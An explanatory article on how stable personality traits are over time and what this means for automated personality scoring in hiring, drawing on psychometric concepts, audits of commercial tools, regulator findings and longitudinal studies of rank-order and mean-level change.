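# The stability of personality traits and automated personality testing in hiring

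## What personality tests in hiring take for granted

A personality test in hiring scores a job applicant on one or more personality traits, and the employer uses the score to help decide whom to interview or hire. A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, and it varies from person to person. Employers have used such tests since the early 1900s. For most of that time, applicants filled in a questionnaire and someone added up the answers. Employers can now buy software that scores applicants from a resume, a LinkedIn page or a recorded interview, sometimes without asking them any questions about personality. An automated personality score is a trait score that software computes from a person's answers, documents, profiles or recordings.

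Using personality tests in hiring assumes that traits last. An employer who scores an applicant in March wants to know how that person will work in September, and probably for some years after that. If traits changed as quickly as moods, the score would describe little more than how the applicant was on the day of the test. Psychologists disagree about how stable traits are, and employers who hire by personality score rely on one answer to that question, usually without having looked into it.

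### Traits, and how a questionnaire scores them

Traits are only one part of personality. *Personality Genomics*, a 2025 article on the genetics of personality, lists them alongside life narratives, identities and goals, and explains how psychologists arrived at a standard list of traits. Human languages have thousands of words for personality, and the field would have made little progress if every researcher had studied a different few. But ratings on these words are correlated. Anxious people also tend to be depressed and fearful, and organized people tend to be hardworking. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers used these correlations to condense the vocabulary into a few broad dimensions. This work led to the Big Five, which has been the standard model for over a quarter of a century.

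The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *A methodology for creating and validating psychological stories*, a paper on using stories to convey and measure traits, describes extraversion as how talkative, assertive and energetic a person is, agreeableness as how good-natured, cooperative and trustful, and conscientiousness as how orderly, responsible and dependable. It describes neuroticism by its opposite, emotional stability, which is roughly how calm a person is. Openness has to do with intellect and imagination. All five are matters of degree, so calling someone an extravert doesn't put them in a distinct category the way calling them left-handed does.

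Some hiring tools instead use DiSC, a commercial product that goes back to a theory the psychologist William Moulton Marston published in 1928. It describes people by their dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the last of which is a separate scale from the Big Five trait of the same name. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) found only limited scholarly work on DiSC, especially on whether it is fit for hiring. *Is DiSC® a good tool for hiring?*, a page on the DiSC website, states that the profiles are "not recommended for pre-employment screening" because they describe styles of working and do not measure the skills or aptitudes a position requires. The page then recommends another product for choosing candidates, so the advice also serves a commercial interest, but it still weakens the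 case for selling DiSC scores to recruiters.

Turning answers into a score takes only arithmetic. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public collection of short statements that people rate on a five-step scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The score for a trait is the sum of these ratings, counted from 1 to 5, or from 5 to 1 for reversed statements, where agreement indicates less of the trait. OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description* sets out the shortest common version, which has four statements per trait, two of them reversed. One of the conscientiousness statements is "Get chores done right away". An applicant who answers the two ordinary conscientiousness statements with a 4 and a 5, and the two reversed ones with a 2 and a 1, scores 4 + 5 + 4 + 5 = 18 on a scale from 4 to 20. The IPIP also offers a 50-item questionnaire that is scored the same way, with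 ten statements per trait.

All of this depends on what people report about themselves, which is an obvious weakness when a job is at stake. Still, *Personality Genomics* notes that ratings by friends and family, and observations of people's language use, tend to give results similar to questionnaires, so it is at least plausible that software could infer a trait from what someone writes or says.

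### Correlation, standard deviation, reliability and validity

Nearly all the evidence on these tests is reported using four terms. One is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. People's heights in inches and in centimetres correlate at 1, because one is always the same multiple of the other. Two unrelated sets of scores correlate at about 0. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one set that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of them and a correlation of 0.50 for 25%.

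The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If applicants average 14 on the conscientiousness scale above, with a standard deviation of 3, an applicant who scores 17 is one standard deviation above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that applicant scored higher than about 84% of the others.

Reliability is the share of the differences between scores that is not measurement error. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and, a minute later, 74 has poor reliability. The usual theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error, so that

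reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 3, the observed variance is 9. A reliability of 0.90 then leaves an error variance of 0.9, which is a typical error of just under one point on a scale of 4 to 20. How much reliability is enough depends on the use. Rhea and colleagues take their standard from the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein, who accept 0.80 for comparing groups but call 0.90 the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals, with 0.95 as the desirable level. Hiring is a decision about individuals.

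A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures and supports the use people make of it. The journalist Hilke Schellmann, who co-wrote that paper, tested an automated phone interview by speaking only German or Chinese, and the software still returned a score for competence in English, which it could not have been measuring. A test can be perfectly reliable and still be invalid, like a scale that always reads four kilograms too high. But it cannot be valid without being reliable, because a score that is mostly error measures nothing well. Researchers on hiring also use "validity" more narrowly, for the correlation between test scores and later job performance.

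### What goes into an automated score and what comes out

The simplest automated score comes from a questionnaire that the applicant fills in on a screen. The software adds up the answers for each trait, which a clerk could do with a scoring key. Some vendors instead use short games and score how applicants play them.

Other tools need nothing from the applicant beyond the application itself. Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products, take the text of a resume or LinkedIn profile and return DiSC scores. According to Rhea and colleagues, Humantic AI rates each of the four traits from 0 to 10 and adds Big Five scores, while Crystal divides 100% among the four, so an applicant can gain on one trait only by losing on another. Both products then score how closely the applicant matches an ideal candidate. The employer defines that ideal, for instance by pointing Humantic AI to an existing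 employee's LinkedIn page, and decides how to use the results. A recruiter might interview everyone with a match score above 90, or rank applicants on steadiness and discard all but the top 25. Neither company has published its training data or explained how it arrived at its advertised accuracy, which is 80% for Crystal and "between 80-100%" for Humantic AI.

Recorded interviews are a third source. In an asynchronous video interview, the applicant answers set questions alone on camera, and software scores the recording. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which presents a dataset for building such systems, reports that earlier systems gave a machine-learning model features that researchers had picked by hand. Newer ones give the transcript, and sometimes the audio and video, to a large language model with instructions informed by psychology. Developers of both kinds need people whose traits have already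 been scored by questionnaire or by human raters, and the paper notes that if those scores are unreliable, the software's scores are less valid.

A language model can also hold the conversation itself. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) tests a system in which a model guides a person through a chat and infers Big Five scores from the replies. The paper compares these scores with the person's results on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and lists hiring among the possible uses.

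The best recent evidence of what employers do comes from Britain. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about automation in recruitment. The employers volunteered, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as neither an audit nor an investigation, so it shows which practices exist but not how common each one is. The ICO's *Key findings* lists most of the kinds of score described above. Employers scored CVs and written applications, ran psychometric assessments and behaviour games, scored interview transcripts, and evaluated the language, tone and content of candidates' speech in video interviews "to predict their ...". The regulator saw no employer using emotion detection. In one example it gives, a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice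 and graduate posts asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take an assessment of the traits it thinks desirable. Much of the appeal is that applicants of that age have little work history to judge.

These scores can decide the outcome of an application. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that software may reject anyone below a set threshold before a recruiter has looked at the application. The ICO concluded that many of the employers it looked at were probably making decisions this way with no meaningful human involvement, and that some did not realise it. Use is likely to grow. In a 2025 survey by the Institute of Student Employers, 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. In the United States, about 80% of Fortune 500 companies use personality tests and more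 than 80 million people a year complete an employment-related quiz, according to Burleigh's *Gen Alpha may never have to write a résumé* (Fortune, 2025). Those figures do not separate automated scoring from ordinary questionnaires.

### A dispute about prediction

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether personality tests help employers choose better people. In 1965 Guion and Gottier reviewed twelve years of studies and found it difficult to advocate the tests "with a clear conscience" as a basis for most employment decisions. That view prevailed for more than 25 years, according to *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007). Then in 1991 two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, favoured the tests, and research on the Big Five in hiring grew rapidly. Neal Schmitt, one of the five former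 journal editors who wrote the 2007 paper, put the average validity at 0.09 in the 1965 review and the best Big Five result of 1991 at 0.13. The raw correlations had hardly changed, but researchers now adjusted them upwards to allow for error in the measures and for the narrower range of people whose performance they could observe. Schmitt thought this was fine for theory but irrelevant to employers, who have to choose on the uncorrected scores. Michael Campion, a co-author, found a median validity for job proficiency of 0.10 before correction and 0.18 after it, compared with 0.20 and 0.40 for tests of cognitive ability. Ones et al. (2007) answered in *In support of personality assessment in organizational settings* that many professionally developed measures predict performance at useful levels and that dismissing the whole field would be counterproductive. The critics replied in *Are We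 Getting Fooled Again?* that they objected only to using the tests in selection, not to personality research.

Squaring Campion's two medians gives about 1% and 3% of the differences in performance. A third editor, Kevin Murphy, cited a much more generous estimate of 15% for all five traits together, with every correction applied, and was still unimpressed. So an employer could learn only a modest amount about performance even from a trait that never changed. The editors argued about prediction and about applicants who fake their answers, but none of the nine questions they took up was whether personality lasts.

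### The assumption beneath the score

In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) brought that neglected question into the auditing of hiring software. They point out that most audits check whether the software treats groups such as men and women alike. This check is useful, but a tool can pass it without measuring anything real. Their example is software that judges an applicant's trustworthiness from facial expressions. Asking whether it works "as intended" makes little sense if nobody can read trustworthiness from a face.

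Their remedy is a matrix, in practice a form that an auditor fills in for each tool. It has seven headings: the tool's name, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, its goal, its data, its function, its assumption, and its "epistemological roots", meaning where the assumption comes from and what critics have said about it. Developers can use the form, as can applicants' advocates and other outsiders, who may have only sales material to work from. They completed it for four products, including Humantic AI. For that tool, they entered personality as the goal, and resumes, LinkedIn profiles and Twitter profiles as the data. The assumption they entered is that personality is a good predictor of job fit. Under roots they wrote "personality types", explaining that personality is stable over time and predicts performance.

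This entry is based on public information and historical research, so it is an interpretation of the product, not an admission by the company. The word "types" is also imprecise, since the Big Five and the numerical DiSC scores both measure degrees. The interpretation is still fair, because a recruiter who compares this week's applicant with one the software scored last spring is treating both scores as current, which makes sense only if the trait has not changed.

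Sloane and colleagues argue that vendors promote constructs with pseudo-scientific roots, some of which recall physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face, and that these constructs treat socially shaped qualities as fixed in a person's nature. An audit that accepted such a construct without question could make it seem respectable. This criticism applies better to reading faces and voices than to the Big Five, which has decades of measurement behind it. They are more careful about personality, saying that some psychologists assume it is stable but that disagreement is "mounting".

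Their practical proposal does not require settling that disagreement. They reason that if a vendor relies on personality being stable, then personality as the software assesses it should also be stable across systems, situations and incidental changes such as the type of file. An outsider can check this by scoring the same people repeatedly, as Rhea and colleagues did with Humantic AI and Crystal. But inferring that scores should be stable across file types from the stability of people's personalities over years requires further premises, chiefly that the score reflects the trait and not much else.

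So far, "stable" has had several meanings. It can mean that a trait lasts, so that people who are more conscientious than their peers today will still be so in ten years. It can also mean that behaviour is consistent across situations, so that someone who is orderly at home is also orderly at work. *Personality network neuroscience*, a paper on the brain basis of individual differences, includes both meanings when it describes traits as "sufficiently" stable within a person and "sufficiently" independent of the situation to predict behaviour. How much is sufficient remains open, and a person could easily have one kind of stability without the other. For example, someone may be talkative at parties for thirty years and say almost nothing in meetings.

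Scores may differ across inputs because of the software, even when nothing about the person has changed. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports a test of this with scores for job match rather than personality. In January and February 2026, the campaign group set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied to them with ten invented candidates who all had the same CV. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the gaps were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

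## Whether people keep their places relative to others

An employer who picks the more conscientious of two applicants is assuming that the difference between them will last. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another over time. Psychologists measure it by testing the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The result, called a retest correlation, is close to 1 if nearly everyone keeps their place and close to 0 if the order on the first test doesn't predict the order on the second.

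Everyone's score can change even when rank-order stability is high. Suppose five applicants score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and five years later each scores 10 points higher. Their order and the gaps between them are the same, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1. An employer with a pass mark of 60 would have accepted one of the five the first time and three the second. W. W. Norton's *Personality Development*, a textbook chapter, has a similar example, in which three children each gain 20 points of agreeableness by young adulthood and their scores at the two ages correlate perfectly.

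This is why findings about stability can seem to contradict each other when they don't. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) deal only with changes in average levels. They left out rank order because they doubted that people naturally think about change relative to others. Their title therefore doesn't conflict with the correlations below.

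If scores follow a bell curve and the retest correlation is 0.70, the higher scorer of two people picked at random has about a 75% chance of scoring higher again on the retest. The chance is 67% at a correlation of 0.50 and 50% at a correlation of 0.

### How stability changes with age

For about two decades the standard reference was the meta-analysis by Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*. They collected 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Longer gaps between tests gave lower correlations, so they compared age groups at a constant gap of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30. It levelled off at around 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. On these figures, an employer who tests a recent graduate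 is measuring traits that are considerably less settled than a 55-year-old's.

Many of the studies available at that time were small, and their measures were only loosely related to the Big Five. In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies published since the start of 2005, with 189 samples and 178,503 people for rank order. Stability again rose steeply in early life, but it levelled off in young adulthood, with little evidence of any increase after 25. This differs most from the earlier curve for people in their thirties and forties, whose stability had appeared to be still rising. It also means that, at least after the mid-twenties, age is a weak reason for an employer to trust one person's score more than another's.

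The same analysis found that broad traits were more stable than the narrower ones that make them up, such as orderliness within conscientiousness. Measures of maladaptive traits were less stable than measures of ordinary traits. The qualities reported by a hiring tool that covers many narrow traits are probably less lasting than those reported by one that covers five broad traits, though the first tool may look more informative.

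Researchers still disagree about whether stability declines late in life. Specht, Egloff and Schmukle (2011) studied 14,718 German adults and found that stability peaked between the ages of 40 and 60 for every Big Five trait except conscientiousness, and then declined. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, re-examined this decline because a more recent study with better methods had not found it. Using four waves of data on 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans, they measured stability over four, eight and twelve years. In the Australian data, stability clearly fell after about age 50. The German results were more mixed but also suggested a decline, though they are not independent of Specht and colleagues' result because both come from the same national panel.

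Seifert and colleagues traced the decline to changes in health. Those changes could also explain why other researchers missed it. People whose health fails are more likely to drop out of a study, so an analysis limited to those who complete every wave excludes them. For hiring, the decline matters mainly for older applicants, and if health is the cause, their age is a poor predictor of it.

Most of this research is on Western Europeans and on White, fairly well-educated Americans. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, tested 1,110 adults of Mexican origin up to six times over 12 years, starting at a median age of about 38. The retest correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. These are at least as high as Roberts and DelVecchio's figures for adults, although the time between tests was nearly twice as long.

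### Six years of medical school

Graduate recruiters are interested in people in their early twenties, just before the age at which Bleidorn and colleagues found that stability levels off. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, Abbiati and Cerutti (2023) followed students who entered Geneva's medical school in 2012 and 2013, at an average age of 21. The students filled in a Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait at the start of their first year and again in their third and sixth years.

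Among the 244 students who completed the first and last questionnaires, the six-year correlations were 0.62 for openness, 0.58 for conscientiousness, 0.57 for neuroticism, 0.55 for extraversion and 0.50 for agreeableness. The average was 0.56, compared with 0.68 over the first half of the course and 0.69 over the second. For conscientiousness, the trait employers tend to care about most, a correlation of 0.58 means that the higher-scoring of two entrants had roughly a 70% chance of still scoring higher six years later.

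These students were all training for one profession, and the sample excluded anyone who failed the competitive examination at the end of the first year. They also answered for research after enrolling, so they had less reason than a job applicant to present themselves well. In another study of students, *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, scores on most traits correlated more strongly between the last two waves than between the first two, which suggests that the students' places relative to one another were still becoming more stable during college. Neuroticism and openness showed no such increase.

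Among the Geneva students, extraversion and agreeableness had the lowest retest correlations. The questionnaire also measured these two traits least consistently, so some of the apparent change in students' relative positions may be due to measurement error.

### From age 14 to age 77

The longest study by far is from Scotland. In 1947 nearly every Scottish schoolchild born in 1936 took an intelligence test. Researchers picked out the 1,208 born on one of six days of that year. When these children were about 14, their teachers gave them a single rating on a five-point scale for each of self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel.

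Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, went looking for them in 2012. By then 417 had died, 89 had emigrated and 68 were untraceable. Of the 635 they invited, 174 took part, and the analysis covers 171, because three had dementia. These participants rated themselves on the same six characteristics. They also asked a spouse, relative or friend to rate them. Since the six ratings tended to go together, Harris and colleagues combined them into one factor, dependability, which is close to conscientiousness. The correlations were:

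| Characteristic | Teacher at 14 and self at 77 | Teacher at 14 and other person at 77 | Self and other person, both at 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Perseverance | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.44 |
| Stability of moods | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Originality | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Desire to excel | −0.01 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| Dependability (combined) | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

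None of the correlations across the 63 years is statistically distinguishable from zero. Harris and colleagues then fitted a more elaborate model that combined the two ratings made at age 77 and allowed for each group of raters' general leanings. They estimated stability at 0.26 for moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the second estimate was just short of statistical significance, and found no clear stability in the other four traits. They acknowledge that the model needs strong assumptions, which would tend to make stability easier to find.

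It is hard to say how much of this is real change. The follow-up group was more intelligent and more dependable than the original sample, and its childhood dependability ratings had only 82% of the original variance. Lower variance reduces correlations, but a loss of this size would only turn 0.13 into about 0.12. The change of raters is a bigger problem. At 77, ratings of the same person by two people at the same time correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48, so even a characteristic that never changed could hardly have produced a much higher correlation between a teacher's rating in 1950 and a spouse's in 2013. Teachers also seem to have rated partly on intelligence, since their dependability ratings correlated at nearly 0.4 with the children's IQ. In addition, each characteristic was measured by a single rating, which is a crude measure.

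Still, other researchers have found more stability with similar materials. In Hawaii, teachers rated over 2,000 children aged 6 to 12, and 799 of them filled in Big Five questionnaires some 40 years later. Harris and colleagues report correlations ranging from 0.00 for neuroticism to 0.29 for extraversion, with 0.25 for conscientiousness. Studies that began with adults generally found higher correlations. Harvard graduates tested at about 22 and again at about 67 showed correlations of 0.19 to 0.38 on three traits. Among 99 men tested in middle age and again 30 years later, the correlations on 13 scales ran from 0.28 to 0.74. Both the age at the first test and the length of the gap seem to matter, and the Scottish study combines an early start with the longest gap. It is good evidence against the idea that character is settled by 14, but it provides very little evidence about an adult whom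 an employer tests today and employs for five years.

### What lowers a retest correlation

Suppose an applicant scores 18 for conscientiousness in March and 15 in September. The applicant may have become less conscientious. Or the answers may reflect a temporary condition, called a state, such as tiredness after a month with little sleep and a sick child. The applicant may also have misread a reversed statement, which is measurement error. All three lower a retest correlation, and two scores are not enough to tell which one occurred.

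*Personality stability and change across the academic semester* reports retest correlations for the Big Five over a single semester. The lowest was 0.54, about the same as the Geneva students' average over six years. Temporary states and measurement error probably explain much of the apparent change, since it is unlikely that so many people really changed places within a few months.

Psychologists have a standard correction for error. Random error in either set of scores pulls the correlation towards zero, by an amount that depends on the reliability of the test, so they divide it out:

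true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability on occasion 1 × reliability on occasion 2)

If the observed correlation is 0.70 and the test has a reliability of 0.80 both times, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is also 0.80, and the true correlation is 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875. After this correction, the first test accounts for 77% of the variance in the second instead of 49%.

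The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability estimate. With a reliability of 0.70 instead of 0.80, the same observed correlation becomes a perfect 1, and with 0.90 it becomes 0.78. Researchers usually estimate reliability from a single sitting, by checking how closely a person's answers to the items for one trait agree. A bad mood that affects all of those answers makes them agree more closely, so this method counts the mood as part of the true score. As a result, the correction removes random error but not the effects of temporary states such as mood.

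The correction also doesn't make any particular applicant's score more accurate. The corrected figure describes how stable the trait would look if the test were perfect, but the employer has a score from an imperfect test. Neal Schmitt's objection to corrected validities also applies here.

With three tests, researchers can estimate reliability from the retest correlations. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (Replication Index, 2019) explains the method, which Heise published in 1969. Error lowers a retest correlation by the same factor however long the gap, whereas real change accumulates. Multiplying the correlation between tests 1 and 2 by the correlation between tests 2 and 3 gives a product that includes the error factor twice, while the correlation between tests 1 and 3 includes it once. Real change affects both equally, so dividing the product by the correlation between tests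 1 and 3 leaves only the error factor, which is the reliability.

The averages from Geneva can serve as an example. The two three-year correlations were 0.675 and 0.692, and the six-year correlation was 0.564, so

reliability = 0.675 × 0.692 ÷ 0.564 ≈ 0.83

and the corrected six-year correlation is 0.564 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.68. This is a rough figure, because it averages five traits and slightly different groups of students. It suggests that error and passing states explain a good part of the shortfall, but that some students did change places between 21 and 26.

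### What a small yearly loss adds up to

If people's true places correlate at 0.96 from one year to the next, and the correlation falls by the same proportion each year, it will be 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66, after ten years. With a test whose reliability is 0.80, the observed correlation would be about 0.53 (0.66 × 0.80). A moderate correlation over ten years can therefore occur even when hardly anyone's place changes much in any one year.

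People misjudge how yearly changes in personality compound. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, asked his Twitter followers how stable personality is over one year once measurement error is removed. Only 11% chose the answer he considers right, above 0.9, while 43% put the upper limit at 0.7. If yearly stability were 0.7, stability over ten years would be only 0.03, and you could predict almost nothing about someone's personality at 40 from their personality at 30.

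Schimmack's own estimate comes from comparing long gaps with short ones. In a study that began with engaged couples in the 1930s, Kelly reported a retest correlation for self-confidence of 0.86 over one year and 0.61 over twenty. If measurement error lowers both correlations by the same factor, dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves only the effect of 19 years of real change. The nineteenth root of 0.61 ÷ 0.86 gives a yearly stability of 0.98. In 1984, James Conley found the same figure from a larger collection of studies, with gaps of up to 45 years.

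Roberts and DelVecchio's averages fit this too. They gave figures for several gaps in a short passage that Schimmack thinks most readers overlook. He sets them against what a yearly stability of 0.98 would imply:

| Gap between tests | Observed average (Roberts and DelVecchio) | Corrected for error (Replication Index) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 5 years | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 10 years | 0.49 | 0.82 |
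| 20 years | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 40 years | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Schimmack reasonably complains that textbooks quote raw correlations as if they measured the stability of personality itself. The observed averages hardly fall over the first ten years, whereas we would expect a larger drop if people were quickly changing places relative to others.

His corrected figures also need caution. All five follow from the assumption of a steady 2% loss each year, so they are not separate findings. They also imply a reliability of only 0.55 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.56, which is low for a personality questionnaire. This may be partly because the averages cover many kinds of test and people of all ages, including children. Something besides error may also disappear within the first year, such as moods or other short-lived changes, which a model with one steady rate of loss does not account for.

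### Splitting a score into lasting and changing parts

Latent state-trait models treat each score as the sum of a lasting trait, a part that changes slowly, a passing state and error. "Latent" means that researchers infer these parts from the pattern of correlations rather than observing them directly.

*Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* applies such a model to ratings of attachment in close relationships. Researchers need several ratings of the same quality on each occasion. Whatever the ratings from one day have in common describes how the person was that day, and the rest is error. The part of these daily results that is common to all occasions belongs to the lasting trait. The other part is specific to the occasion, but some of it may carry over to the next one, so that neighbouring occasions resemble each other more than distant ones do. Separating a slow change from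 a permanent trait takes at least four occasions, and few studies of personality have that many.

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, got around the shortage by fitting a model of this family to retest correlations from many smaller studies. They estimated that about 70% of the reliable variance in personality is lasting. The other 30% changes, and quickly, with a yearly stability of only 0.3. The true correlation after a given number of years is then

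lasting share + changing share × (yearly stability of the changing share)^years

which gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.79 after one year and practically 0.70 from the fifth year on. With a reliability of 0.80, an employer who retested the staff would see about 0.63 after one year and 0.56 after five, and then no further decline. On this model most people who have an unusually disorganized year return to their normal level soon afterwards.

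Better data later supported the estimate of the lasting share but not the estimate of how quickly the changing part fades. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey of the general population, gave its members a 15-item Big Five questionnaire in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. Schimmack (2019), in *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years*, found that the lasting share ranged from 64% for conscientiousness to 74% for extraversion, close to the earlier 70%. But the changing part had a yearly stability of around 0.7, not 0.3. With a lasting share of 70%, the true correlation would be 0.91 after one year, 0.75 after five and 0.71 after ten. Real changes in personality would take years to fade, long enough to matter in a job.

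The panel measured each trait with only three items. The model corrects for the resulting error, but such short scales may capture each trait too narrowly. The panel did have the four waves the method requires and a large sample of ordinary adults, so its estimate of how long changes last deserves more weight than the one assembled from smaller studies.

### Whether the decline ever stops

The two kinds of model predict different retest correlations over very long intervals. If every influence on personality can change, the correlation keeps shrinking towards zero, though if it is multiplied by 0.98 each year, it would still be 0.13 after a century. If some influences never change, the correlation eventually levels off. In Anusic and Schimmack's model, that level is about 0.70 before measurement error lowers it.

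Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, argued that psychologists needed to examine the whole pattern of correlations over time, and what produces it, to settle their disputes about stability. Their model combines chance events, the effects that people and their surroundings have on each other, and "developmental constancies", influences that stay the same throughout life. Genes are the obvious candidate. If constancies matter, the correlation between earlier and later scores should level off above zero as the time between tests increases.

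Some evidence suggests that part of people's relative standing is stable over the long term. Schimmack points to a study that tested people at the beginning of college, at the end of it and at about age 40. The average correlation was 0.68 across college and 0.62 from then to 40. If change simply accumulated, the correlation across the whole period should have been 0.68 × 0.62, or 0.42, but it was 0.55. Random error can't explain the gap, because the figures were already corrected for it, but passing states might. If many students were in an unusual state around graduation, both shorter correlations would be lower and the long one would be unaffected. The German panel is stronger evidence, because its four waves allow some check for this. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (Damian and colleagues, 2019) still found a stable component after 50 years.

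The evidence on the other side comes mostly from longer gaps between tests. A large American study of midlife tested people three times, about ten years apart. Neuroticism correlated at 0.78 and 0.80 over the two ten-year gaps and at 0.72 over the full twenty years, and the other four traits also showed lower correlations over twenty years than over either ten. In Anusic and Schimmack's model, the decline ends within a few years, so the ten-year and twenty-year correlations should have been equal. Schimmack himself concludes on Replication Index that the model overestimates the lasting share. The older studies he tabulates show a steeper fall. Extraversion correlated at 0.65 over 19 years in one sample and at 0.26 over 45 years in another, and neuroticism at 0.62 and 0.33. Roberts and DelVecchio's average correlation also drops considerably between gaps of 20 and 40 years, with no sign of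 levelling off.

In a comment on the blog, Conley himself added the objection that the American study used the same questionnaire every time. He suspects that practice made people's answers more consistent. In his own model, he assumed different but comparable measures on each occasion. If he is right, the corrected figures from that study, which put stability over twenty years between 0.83 and 0.92, are somewhat too high, and stability actually declines faster.

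By a rough calculation, the Scottish study also seems to fit a slow decline better than a permanent level. If the true correlation is multiplied by 0.98 each year, it falls to 0.28 after 63 years. If different raters of the same person agree at about 0.4, as they did at age 77, the study should have found a correlation of about 0.11 under this decline, or about 0.28 under a permanent level of 0.70. The highest correlation Harris and colleagues found with the original ratings was 0.12, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.27. But their participants were 14 at the start, well before stability levels off, so they may have lost many of their original places by 25 and kept their new ones ever since.

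The dispute remains open because a permanent trait and a very slowly changing one look alike for decades. A trait that fades by 1% a year keeps 89% of its original strength after 12 years, the full length of the German data. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test adults at least four times over 40 years or more, preferably with different questionnaires. Schimmack thinks the choice of model has little effect on the estimates over gaps of less than ten years, and few employers need a score to last longer than that.

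## Whether people change on average and one by one

Two employees can both become more conscientious while keeping the same rank relative to each other. A retest correlation would not show this change, so researchers also measure mean-level change and individual change. Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score over time, usually expressed in standard deviations. If a group averages 14 on the four-item conscientiousness scale at age 20 and 15.5 at age 40, and the standard deviation is 3, its mean-level change is half a standard deviation. Individual change is the change in one person's score. It can be large even when the group's average stays the same, because some people's increases can offset other people's decreases.

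Profile consistency is the extent to which a person keeps the same pattern of high and low traits over time. Someone who was more neurotic than sociable at 16 and still is at 66 has kept that part of the pattern, regardless of how other people's scores have changed. Researchers usually measure it by correlating a person's trait scores on one date with the same person's scores on another, which gives each participant a separate correlation. Wright and Jackson (2022) point out in *Are Some People More Consistent?* that some people are more consistent than others. A retest correlation doesn't show these differences because it describes a whole group.

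### One group of people after 50 years

In *Sixteen going on sixty-six*, Damian and colleagues applied all of these measures to the same data. They compared 1,795 Americans' questionnaire answers from high school with their answers 50 years later. Both sets were self-reports, so the comparison avoids the Scottish study's problem of a change in raters.

People's rankings relative to one another and their average scores can change independently, and here both had changed. The rankings were largely different, with an average retest correlation of 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. The average score had moved by about half a standard deviation per trait, generally towards being calmer, more considerate and more responsible, which psychologists call maturation.

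To say that a particular person has changed, researchers have to rule out measurement error. On a scale with a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.80, the typical error in one score is 3 × √0.20, or about 1.3 points, and the typical error in the difference between two scores is about 1.9. A change counts as reliable if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.9, or about 3.7 points, because error alone would produce a change that large less than 5% of the time. Damian and colleagues found reliable change in 20% to 60% of people, depending on the trait. The others may have changed too, but by amounts too small for the questionnaire to detect.

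People's profiles at the two ages correlated at 0.37 on average. Part of that correlation arises because most people share a similar pattern of higher and lower self-ratings, so even two strangers' profiles correlate to some extent. When the researchers removed the average profile, the correlation fell to 0.17. Profiles also became more typical with age. The correlation between a person's profile and the average one rose from 0.51 in adolescence to 0.62 at the follow-up.

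### "Set like plaster"

Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, who developed one of the main Big Five questionnaires, are the best-known defenders of the view that personality is largely fixed by about 30. They took the title of a 1994 chapter, "Set like plaster?", from William James, who wrote in 1890 that by 30 most people's character has set and will not soften again. On their biological theory, traits are inborn dispositions that mature through childhood and adolescence, much as the body does, and ordinary experience does little to change them afterward.

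According to Replication Index's *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* (2021), Costa and McCrae accepted in a 2019 review with Löckenhoff that neuroticism falls and that agreeableness and conscientiousness rise over adult life, by about one T-score point a decade. T-scores have a standard deviation of 10, so this adds up to half a standard deviation between the ages of 20 and 70. The disagreement is therefore about how much people change after 30 and why.

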